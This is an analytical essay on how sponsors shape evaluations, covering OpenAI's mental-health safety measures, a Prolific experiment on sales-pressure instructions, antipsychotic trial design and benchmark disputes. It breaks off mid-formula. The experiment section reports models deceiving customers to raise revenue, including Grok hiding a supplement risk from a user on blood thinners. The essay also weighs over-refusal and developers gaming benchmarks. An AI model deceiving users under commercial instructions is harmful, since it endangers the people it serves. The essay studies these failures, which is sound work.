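More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote model answers, analysed and rated responses, and advised on the approach. OpenAI says it defines a problem, starts to measure it and then has outside experts review the definitions. The clinicians could therefore correct the categories, but OpenAI drafted them and made the final decisions.

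OpenAI reported improvement on three measures: an estimate from live conversations, an automated test in which language models grade the answers, and a comparison by clinicians of more than 1,800 responses. The table gives the reduction in bad answers on each. The reductions for the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's published scores. On mental health, for example, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 percent, so the share of bad ones fell from 73 to 8 percent.

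| Area | Live conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every area. However, they compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, whereas the other two measures compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5. The clinicians' result could be lower because GPT-4o was better than the August model, because the automated graders were too generous, or because the two sets of conversations differed. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is correct.

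The automated test also favoured the newer model, for much the same reason as Astra's jailbreak test did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases where its existing models answered poorly. The jump from 27 to 92 percent is probably too big for this to explain all of it, but the choice of cases makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

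OpenAI reported a 65 percent reduction in bad answers in live conversations but not the starting rate, so the reduction doesn't show how many people still get bad answers. If ChatGPT had answered one in ten of the suicidal users badly, about 42,000 people a week would still get a bad answer after the reduction. If it had answered one in 100 badly, about 4,200 would.

What counts as a bad answer is uncertain. When clinicians rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Individual differences partly even out over 1,800 responses, so the disagreement does not cancel the improvement. But it does mean that OpenAI could have chosen a stricter or looser standard and found respectable clinicians to support either.

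### Mental health tests in the system cards

When OpenAI releases new models, it now publishes results from tests of how they respond to distressed users. In its newer tests, a second AI system plays a troubled user and responds to whatever the model says, so each conversation can develop differently. This should catch failures that appear only after a long exchange. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

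In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra also did better on harder cases in which no single message reveals that a user may be planning self-harm or violence, and on six tests of how it treats teenagers. As before, OpenAI built the simulated conversations around its earlier models' weaknesses, and it stressed that the error rates are not typical of everyday use.

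Newer models have not always scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable messages on self-harm fell from 97.6 percent with GPT-5.2 Instant to 92.4 percent with GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant. On emotional reliance, the share fell from 99.5 percent with GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.3 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, a change that OpenAI did not find statistically significant. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5 Instant, after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but its decision to release the model again depended on evidence that only OpenAI could see.

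These scores also depend on whether they count answers or conversations. Suppose a model gives 20 answers in a conversation and each has a 91.3 percent chance of being acceptable. If failures are independent, only about 16 percent of conversations will have none (0.913 multiplied by itself 20 times). If the failures all occur together in a few disastrous conversations, more than 90 percent of conversations will have none. The published score is the same in both cases, and that average would matter little to a family whose child had one of the disastrous conversations.

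Outside researchers have posed as distressed users to see what ChatGPT says, and Psychiatric Times, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, acknowledges that independent tests found the later model significantly better. Outsiders can also run HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of medical answers, but they cannot rerun the company's private simulations or check its counts of live conversations. OpenAI pointed out in November 2025 that live measurement shows how common a problem is, while the prepared tests come closer to a worst case. Outsiders can imitate a worst case, but they need OpenAI's data to learn how common it is.

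Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI openly revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. If it made a similar mistake in the private tests, nobody outside the company could find it.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November, plaintiffs filed seven more suits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions. None of these cases had reached trial by early 2026, so the claims about what caused the deaths remained unproven.

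An earlier case concerned Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters and companions. The mother of a 14-year-old who died in February 2024 sued Character.AI and Google that October. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, which does not establish that the chatbot caused a death.

Commentators often blur this distinction. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) states as fact in its introduction that a 14-year-old died after an AI companion cultivated dependency and ignored suicidal thoughts. Later it says more carefully that such products "have been alleged" to do these things. Conversation logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but a court would also have to consider what else was happening in the person's life.

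Lawsuits could still uncover the best evidence about OpenAI's motives, as they did for Study 329. Emails in which managers discussed putting growth ahead of users' safety would be strong evidence, though they would help the company's defence if they showed that managers rejected the idea.

### An experiment with sales pressure

*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, March 2026) directly tests whether a commercial goal makes a chatbot treat people worse. The researchers, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and AI testing, changed the instructions given to eight models. Businesses that build products on a model write such instructions, and customers normally don't see them.

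They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping, and ran each at five levels of pressure, for a total of 160 versions. At the lowest level, the model was a neutral assistant. At the next three levels, it was told first to help customers find suitable products, then to meet sales targets, and then to maximise revenue. At the highest level, revenue was the only measure of success, and the model was told not to mention any reservation that might make a customer hesitate. The products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer.

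One version of Anthropic's Claude played the customer and another, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the conversations from 1 (the model protected the user) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful instructions). The researchers called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. The average score was 1.08 with neutral instructions and rose steeply under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 never failed catastrophically, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 2 percent of the time. Rates for the other six models ranged from 17 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 41 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1. In one conversation, Grok told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

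The models were no more careful when the stakes were higher, and five of the eight behaved worse when the potential harm was greater. This may partly reflect the choice of scenarios, since several models did worst on healthcare, where mistakes can be especially dangerous. Isolating the effect of severity would have required varying only the potential harm within each scenario.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, which raises the possibility of favouritism. Petrova and Burden compared its grades with those of human raters and other models, and found a strong correlation with the humans (0.84, where 1 is perfect) and almost no favouritism. The exact failure rates are less reliable. Petrova and Burden attribute them to the highest level of pressure, but 2 percent of 32 scenarios is less than one scenario, so the rates must come from repeated runs or a wider set of conversations.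 They also count "over 350" catastrophic conversations in one place and 500 in another. And one example from the middle level makes revenue the model's sole objective, which is much stronger than the description of that level. The contrast between neutral and extreme instructions is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of models with similar failure rates may not be.

The experiment shows that a business can make many models act against its customers' interests with a few sentences of instructions. It also shows that training can prevent this, because two of the models mostly resisted. It does not show how often real businesses write such instructions, or why OpenAI or any other developer chose its safety policies. The researchers invented the shops and the sales targets, and all eight models have since been superseded.

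### Growth, caution and the case for counting psychological harm

The psychiatrist Allen Frances did not blame money for the mistakes he saw in DSM-5, but he does blame it for the dangers of chatbots. In Psychiatric Times' *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), he and two other psychiatrists argue that companies put user engagement ahead of medicine's rule to do no harm. They write that a chatbot that validates whatever people say can comfort someone with a mild problem but is extremely dangerous for someone with delusions or mania. They want companies to test chatbots for safety before release and to report all adverse effects.

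The psychiatrists' account of the incentive is too simple. They write that chatbots work to increase advertising revenue, but ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every answer, so a subscriber who chats all night can cost it money. OpenAI still benefits when people become attached, because it needs them to keep their subscriptions and investors watch its number of users. The psychiatrists also complained that companies had not sought advice from mental health professionals. Two weeks later OpenAI described its work with more than 170 clinicians, which at least partly answers that complaint, though by then ChatGPT had been available for almost three years.

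OpenAI can also point out that it published its estimates though apparently no law required it to. Windows Central's writer knew of no other AI company of that size that had shared such data. The numbers led to alarming headlines, and a company concerned only with its image might have kept them private. But OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over a suicide, so it also had reason to show that it took the problem seriously.

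The strongest argument for fewer restrictions concerns users who are not in distress. If ChatGPT wrongly restricted 1 percent of 800 million users, it would inconvenience eight million people, almost seven times as many as showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Altman said in October 2025 that restrictions meant to protect vulnerable people had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for many others, and that the company would relax them. An unnecessary refusal can also do harm, for example when a grieving person wants to talk and gets only a hotline number. But a needless warning does much less harm than encouraging a suicidal person, so comparing the numbers of people affected does not settle how cautious the chatbot should be.

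Williams and Scurrell argue that developers' own tests will miss much of the psychological harm, even if everyone involved is sincere. Most testers are adult professionals, who recognise manipulation that a child or a confused older person might not. Dependence can also build up over months, while a test before release covers one long conversation at most. The researchers propose measuring how hard people find it to stop a session, how often they come back, and whether the chatbot replaces time with other people. The closest precedent, they say, is monitoring drugs after approval, which can detect harms that trials were too short or too small to find.

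Psychological harm is worth treating as a safety matter, even though a single crisis falls far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A small increase in risk across hundreds of millions of users could injure more people than a spectacular accident. To find out whether ChatGPT increases the risk, researchers would need to follow similar people who use it to different degrees, or randomly assign some users to a less agreeable version. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT on real users to see which they prefer. It could use the same method, with consent and a way to stop early, to see which leaves them better off.

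## Antipsychotic trials: how design choices favour the sponsor's drug

From the mid-1990s, several drug companies ran trials comparing their newer antipsychotics with those of rivals. Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia, which can cause hallucinations, delusions and loss of interest in life. The older drugs often cause movement disorders such as stiffness, tremor and restlessness. The newer ones were expected to be gentler and more effective, though some cause a lot of weight gain. Each sponsor nearly always reported that its own drug had done better, even when two companies had tested the same two drugs.

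### The sponsor's drug wins in 27 of 30 abstracts

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of which had company funding. They hid the doses and the drugs' names in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials. Two physicians who did not know who had paid for the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and agreed that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either drug, a result at least this good for the sponsors would occur less than once in 200,000 tries. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

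The circle in the paper's title is impossible if each drug has a fixed place in a ranking. It summarises the problem more than it reports a measured result, because the five pairs of drugs that Heres and colleagues tabulated by sponsor do not include quetiapine. But different sponsors' trials did produce contradictory results for the same pair of drugs. For example, Eli Lilly's trials tended to favour its olanzapine over risperidone, while those of Janssen, which makes risperidone, tended to favour risperidone.

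The 90 percent figure partly measures how the companies presented their results. The physicians' six-point scale had no neutral score, so they had to rate one drug as slightly better even when an abstract described the two as about equal. In those cases, a little favourable wording about the sponsor's drug could be enough for the abstract to count in its favour.

### How a trial with honest data can favour one drug

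Two members of the team also read the full reports, this time knowing who the sponsors were, and looked for anything that could have helped the sponsor's drug. The most obvious factor was the dose of the rival drug. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders without working better. Janssen used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Its competitors consistently used more, and some allowed 10 or even 12 mg. The earliest of these trials probably began before the evidence on dose was available, but the sponsors of the later ones could have used it.

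Suppose a company tests its new drug against risperidone, with 200 patients in each group. The drugs relieve symptoms equally well, and at sensible doses each causes movement disorders in 10 percent of patients, so a fair trial would find about 20 cases in each group. If the sponsor instead uses 10 mg of risperidone, and that dose causes movement disorders in 25 percent of patients, the trial would find about 50 cases on risperidone and 20 on the new drug. Chance alone would produce such a large gap only about once in 10,000 trials. The sponsor can therefore truthfully report a highly significant advantage, although it comes entirely from the dose.

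A rival drug looks less effective when its dose is too low. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. In several trials, patients took less than 400 mg of clozapine on average, although patients who have not responded to other drugs may need 600 mg or more. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites a study by Rochon and colleagues, which found that when doses were unequal, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose.

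How quickly doctors raise the dose can also favour the sponsor's drug. They must increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but patients can start olanzapine at full strength. In a trial lasting a few weeks, raising the rival drug's dose slowly leaves it less time to work at full dose, while raising it quickly may cause more side effects.

Sponsors can also favour their drug through the choice of patients. By the time some newer drugs were tested against risperidone, it had been on sale for more than five years and many patients had already tried it. If a trial admits people whom risperidone has already failed to help, those assigned to it again will probably do badly, while those assigned to the new drug are taking it for the first time. Readers could seldom tell from the reports whether a trial had excluded such people.

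In trials against placebo, a sponsor may give everyone a placebo for the first week or so and remove those who improve. The remaining patients should respond less to placebo, which makes the drug's advantage look bigger. The effect may be small, because the people who improve in the first week are not always the ones who would have improved by the sixth week.

Sponsors can also continue a trial only with patients who have already done well on the drug. Suppose 100 people start treatment, 50 improve, and 40 of those stay well for a year. A follow-up of the 50 would show 80 percent success, although only 40 percent of those who started improved and stayed well. This design is reasonable for studying relapse, since people have to recover before they can relapse. Heres and colleagues objected to using it to show how much patients improve.

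The sponsor also chooses what to measure. If its drug is known to have little effect on weight, it can compare weight gain with that on a drug known to cause it, and the result is hardly in doubt. A trial of memory and attention may use a battery of tests. Like the 28 measures in Study 329, these give a drug several chances to look better by luck. One research group corrected for the number of tests in one study but not in a similar one.

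Some sponsors set out to show only that their drug was not much worse than the rival, so they had to decide how much worse was acceptable. In two reports, the new drug had to achieve just over 60 percent of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered symptom scores by 20 points, the new drug would pass as long as the trial could rule out an improvement of less than about 12 points.

Sponsors can also choose how to handle dropouts, either by using each patient's last available score or by analysing only the patients still in the trial. In the imaginary risperidone trial, suppose that half of the patients with movement disorders quit after improving by 8 points, while everyone else finishes and improves by 20. Using last scores, the average improvement is 19.4 points on the new drug and 18.5 on risperidone. Among those who finish, the average is 20 on both drugs. A sponsor who sees both results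 before choosing can report the one that favours its drug. When the analysis of last scores showed no significant difference, some reports described by Heres and colleagues gave most space to the patients who had stayed in the trial.

Finally, the way results are reported can favour the sponsor's drug. One abstract detailed a significant advantage in movement disorders, but mentioned the drug's less favourable side effects without stating whether those differences were significant. Some reports on olanzapine lacked information on weight gain and sleepiness, both very likely with that drug. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences with different first authors, which could make one result look like several independent ones.

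Heres and colleagues considered most of these design problems subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. They pointed out that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether it had mattered. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients per group. The link between sponsor and conclusion is evidence of the second grade, but the list of design choices offers only possible explanations for it. One of their suggested remedies is to ask the rival drug's manufacturer to recommend its dose.

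### A publicly funded comparison

The National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency, had already taken that approach in a large trial called CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness). The drug companies donated supplies and advised on the doses of their own products, but had no other part in the design or analysis. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reported the main results.

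CATIE randomly assigned 1,493 patients at 57 American sites to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, an older and cheaper one. The trial was double-blind, and doctors could prescribe one to four identical capsules a day for up to 18 months. The primary outcome was whether the patient stopped taking the drug for any reason. People stop when a drug doesn't work or when they can't stand its side effects, so this measure reflects both.

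| Drug | Stopped for any reason | Stopped because it did not work well enough | Stopped because of side effects | Median time to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% | 15% | 19% | 9.2 months |
| Risperidone | 74% | 27% | 10% | 4.8 months |
| Perphenazine (older) | 75% | 25% | 16% | 5.6 months |
| Ziprasidone | 79% | 24% | 15% | 3.5 months |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 28% | 15% | 4.6 months |

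Three of the four newer drugs did no better than perphenazine, at a time when newer drugs had 90 percent of the American market. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but its advantage over perphenazine was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Thirty percent of patients on olanzapine gained at least 7 percent of their body weight, compared with 7 to 16 percent on the other drugs.

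Most earlier trials had used haloperidol, a more potent drug, as the older drug in the comparison. Lieberman and colleagues chose perphenazine for CATIE and kept its dose fairly low, because they thought movement disorders might have biased the earlier comparisons. Rates of movement disorders in CATIE did not differ significantly between the drugs, but 8 percent of patients on perphenazine stopped taking it because of them, compared with 2 to 4 percent on the other drugs.

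CATIE also had limits. It provides little evidence about the risk of tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause, because the disorder often takes years to appear and the trial lasted 18 months. The researchers also did not give perphenazine to the 231 patients who already had the disorder. The comparisons with perphenazine and ziprasidone had fewer patients than the others and could have missed a real difference.

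Critics also objected to the doses. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, the average olanzapine dose of about 20 mg is usually considered equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, 800 mg of quetiapine or 6 mg of risperidone. By that standard, patients took roughly a third less of the other three drugs, so some of olanzapine's lead may have come from its dose. But CATIE's doses were close to what American doctors generally prescribed, except that those of olanzapine and quetiapine were higher. Public funding removed the sponsor's motive to make one drug win, but the choice of doses could still favour one.

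### Looking for the sponsor effect in the data

The pattern that Heres and colleagues found extends beyond psychiatry. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

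Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on standard quality checks, and they did better on blinding. These checks cover things like whether researchers assigned patients properly and kept track of them, but not whether the rival drug's dose was fair, so a trial that gave too high a dose of the rival could pass them all. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, which is consistent with some of the bias being in the wording.

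Most of the sponsor's advantage in antipsychotic trials may come from which outcomes companies choose to report in their abstracts. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), by a team that overlapped with the one behind the 2006 review, pooled the scores from 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. The researchers decided in advance which outcomes to extract, so the companies' choices did not affect the comparison. Olanzapine was better than risperidone by 1.9 points on a symptom scale that runs from 30 to 210, risperidone was better than quetiapine by 3.2, and olanzapine was also better than quetiapine, so the circular ranking from the 2006 review disappeared. Leaving out the company-sponsored trials did not change the results, and the sponsor made a significant difference for only one pair, clozapine and risperidone.

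Two other analyses compared newer drugs with older ones. Davis, Chen and Glick's *Issues that May Determine the Outcome of Antipsychotic Trials* (2008) examined 124 trials and found no industry bias in the numbers. *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia* (2009) found no consistent effect of sponsorship or of the older drug's dose.

These results weaken the case that sponsors' design choices distorted the evidence on efficacy, but they don't rule it out. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (2008) reports that Davis and his co-authors acknowledged that companies had supported almost all of their trials, which left few independent ones for comparison. The head-to-head analysis tested for a sponsor effect only in symptom scores, so it would miss extra movement disorders caused by giving the rival drug at too high a dose. It also suggested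 that low doses might explain why clozapine, which it described as the more effective drug, did not do better. In trials with average doses above 400 mg, clozapine beat risperidone.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a more direct method and did find a sponsor effect in the numerical results. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, it compared how the same drug did against the same rival or placebo when different parties paid. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three others. On average, a drug's advantage was about 49 percent larger when its own maker was involved.

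About three-quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials. The antipsychotic trials alone were too few to show a clear effect or to rule one out. Unpublished trials seemed to explain much of the overall effect. Measurable features such as dose, trial length and patients' age explained about 4 percent, though the true share could be as high as 45 percent. Oostrom also had no data on subtler choices, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

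### Do companies just back the better drug?

Drug companies can reply that they fund comparisons they have good reason to expect to win, which is sensible when a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, by Oostrom's figures. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* summarises a 2003 review by Joel Lexchin and colleagues that lists this among the possible explanations for companies' favourable results.

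Oostrom found some support for the reply, since companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do. But companies also test their drugs against weaker alternatives. Similarly, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials published between 2018 and 2020 and found that company-funded ones more often used a placebo or no comparator. Testing more effective drugs and choosing weaker comparators both raise sponsors' success rates in broad comparisons like Cochrane's, even if nobody distorts any individual trial.

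The reply is weaker when two companies test the same pair of drugs. Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and Janssen, which makes risperidone, could not both be right that their own drug was better overall, but each could be right about a particular outcome. In the CATIE trial, patients stayed on olanzapine longer but gained less weight on risperidone. If that is the kind of advantage each company expected, its confidence was justified, but only because it could choose which outcome to measure.

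A sponsor's drug can still do worse than its competitor. In two trials funded by the maker of aripiprazole, another newer antipsychotic, patients improved five points less on aripiprazole than on olanzapine. Ziprasidone's maker tested its drug at full dose against a low dose of amisulpride, and the report left out the scores for symptoms such as hallucinations, which need a higher dose of amisulpride. Even so, fewer patients quit amisulpride than ziprasidone for lack of effect.

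## AI benchmarks: who pays for the test, configures it and picks the comparison

An AI developer can raise its score on a benchmark without improving its model, much as a drug company can make its antipsychotic look better than a rival's without falsifying anything. The developer can pay for the test and see the questions, try many versions and publish only the best result, choose a setup that suits its model, or pick an opponent likely to do badly. Between 2024 and 2026, each of these choices led to a dispute.

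### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models could solve about 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

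Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms a few weeks later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that even some of the benchmark paper's named authors didn't know.

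OpenAI could have gained from its access to the test problems without training o3 on the answers. A developer makes many versions of a model before release. If it can score each one on the real test, it can keep the version that scores highest, and that score will be partly luck. It can also train on similar problems. A senior member of Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training, but outsiders cannot check this.

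When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10 percent. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the low score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated in December.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work. It also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model does much worse on these problems than on the rest, its developer has probably benefited from seeing the other answers. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a modest benefit. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

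The evidence that OpenAI's money influenced the score is a financial tie, which is evidence of the fourth grade. The tie was closer than most, since OpenAI owned the test and had a say in when anyone could mention it. Still, OpenAI's models clearly became good at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, and its models have also solved open problems, whose answers could not have leaked because nobody knew them.

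### Llama 4 and the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisation behind it, LMArena, turns the votes into a score like a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena tightened its own policies. When it added the downloadable version to the ranking, that version came 32nd, more than 100 points lower.

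Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how LMArena treated different companies. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let a few large developers test variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, so they had their own interest in the findings.

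Picking the best of several scores produces a gain even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true quality plus a random error that depends on who happened to vote. Suppose a developer enters ten equal variants. The chance that all ten errors fall below a given value is the chance for one variant multiplied by itself ten times:

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

On a bell curve, 93.3 percent of measurement errors fall below 1.5 standard deviations. So half the time, the luckiest of the ten variants will score more than 1.5 standard deviations above its true quality. The average gain is also about 1.5 standard deviations, rising to about 2 for 27 variants.

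On the Arena's scale, a variant with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of ten such variants would gain roughly 10 points by luck, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 13. Luck could move a model up a few places where scores are close, but it explains little of the gap between Meta's two versions. The experimental version really was better at winning votes, but that doesn't mean it was more useful. OpenAI learned this in the same month, when users liked a version of ChatGPT that flattered them.

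LMArena replied that it had been open about testing before release, and that it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more variants than another. It also disputed some of the study's figures. Testing several variants is defensible only if the company releases the version it entered. Choosing the variant people prefer is then ordinary product development, and votes cast after release will gradually correct a lucky score. Meta did not release the version it entered.

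The evidence is better for Meta than in the FrontierMath case. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not led that team and was starting his own company. His remark is close to evidence of the third grade, but it comes from a former insider rather than Meta, and it describes what the team did more than why.

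### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned that score, but that it scored 70.3 percent on the benchmark's standard setup.

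ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explained the two setups when it tested the previous model. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and retains only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The gap was widest at low reasoning effort, where the scores were 17.5 and 98 percent. The adapted setup was also cheaper. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard setup.

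OpenAI had argued for different settings five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. It found that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves from a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the two settings OpenAI uses in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep the comparison fair.

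Both scores are legitimate because they measure different things. The standard score shows how models compare when they all get the same limited help. The adapted score is more relevant to someone who plans to use OpenAI's model through OpenAI's software, since it is closer to what they would be buying. Identical treatment can still disadvantage some models, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software deletes it. But an adapted score includes the benefit of the developer's engineering as well as the model's own ability.

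The choice of setup even determines which company is ahead. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 percent to 97.7. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2 to 70.3 on the standard setup, so each company could truthfully advertise a win.

Comparisons over time can also mislead when the test setup changes. The same results page lists 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July, using the standard setup, and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 in September, using the adapted one. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI put the 99.9 percent figure in the first paragraph of its launch announcement and left out the 62.7. ARC Prize published both on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

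The evidence of commercial influence here is grade four. ARC Prize began reporting a second setup soon after OpenAI complained, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the change, but nothing published shows that the complaint caused it. OpenAI also made its case in public and had a good technical argument. A drug company that objected to a low dose of its product in a rival's trial could likewise be acting in its own interest and still be right.

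### MAI-DxO and the physicians

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with human doctors. In each of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system or doctor starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. MAI-DxO uses a language model to play several doctors who debate the case. It was right 80 percent of the time, or 85.5 percent in its most thorough configuration, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20 percent.

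The physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. They were all generalists, while the journal picks cases that can puzzle specialists. In practice, a generalist would look things up or refer the patient. Microsoft acknowledged the restriction and said it wanted to measure unaided human performance. That is reasonable to measure, but it provides little evidence of how the system compares with ordinary medical care.

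In October 2026 Microsoft published a new study in *Science*, which it summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. This time the physicians could use reference materials. They got 36 percent of the journal's very hard cases right, and MAI-DxO got 83 percent. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 47 and 80 percent. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians on the hard cases and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency ones, compared with at least four times in 2025.

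The reference materials may not explain the whole rise from 20 to 36 percent, because the two studies could also have differed in their physicians and cases. To isolate the materials' effect, Microsoft would have to let a randomly chosen half of the physicians use them. MAI-DxO still scored much higher than physicians who had the materials, so comparing it with physicians who lacked them exaggerated a real advantage.

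Microsoft's conduct is hard to fault by the standards of drug trials, because it disclosed the weakness of its first comparison and improved on it within about 16 months. But it designed both studies of its own product, so the evidence of influence is of the fourth grade.

### How much zero failures can prove

In a safety test, the best possible result is that nothing goes wrong, and it is easy to read too much into that. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

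(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

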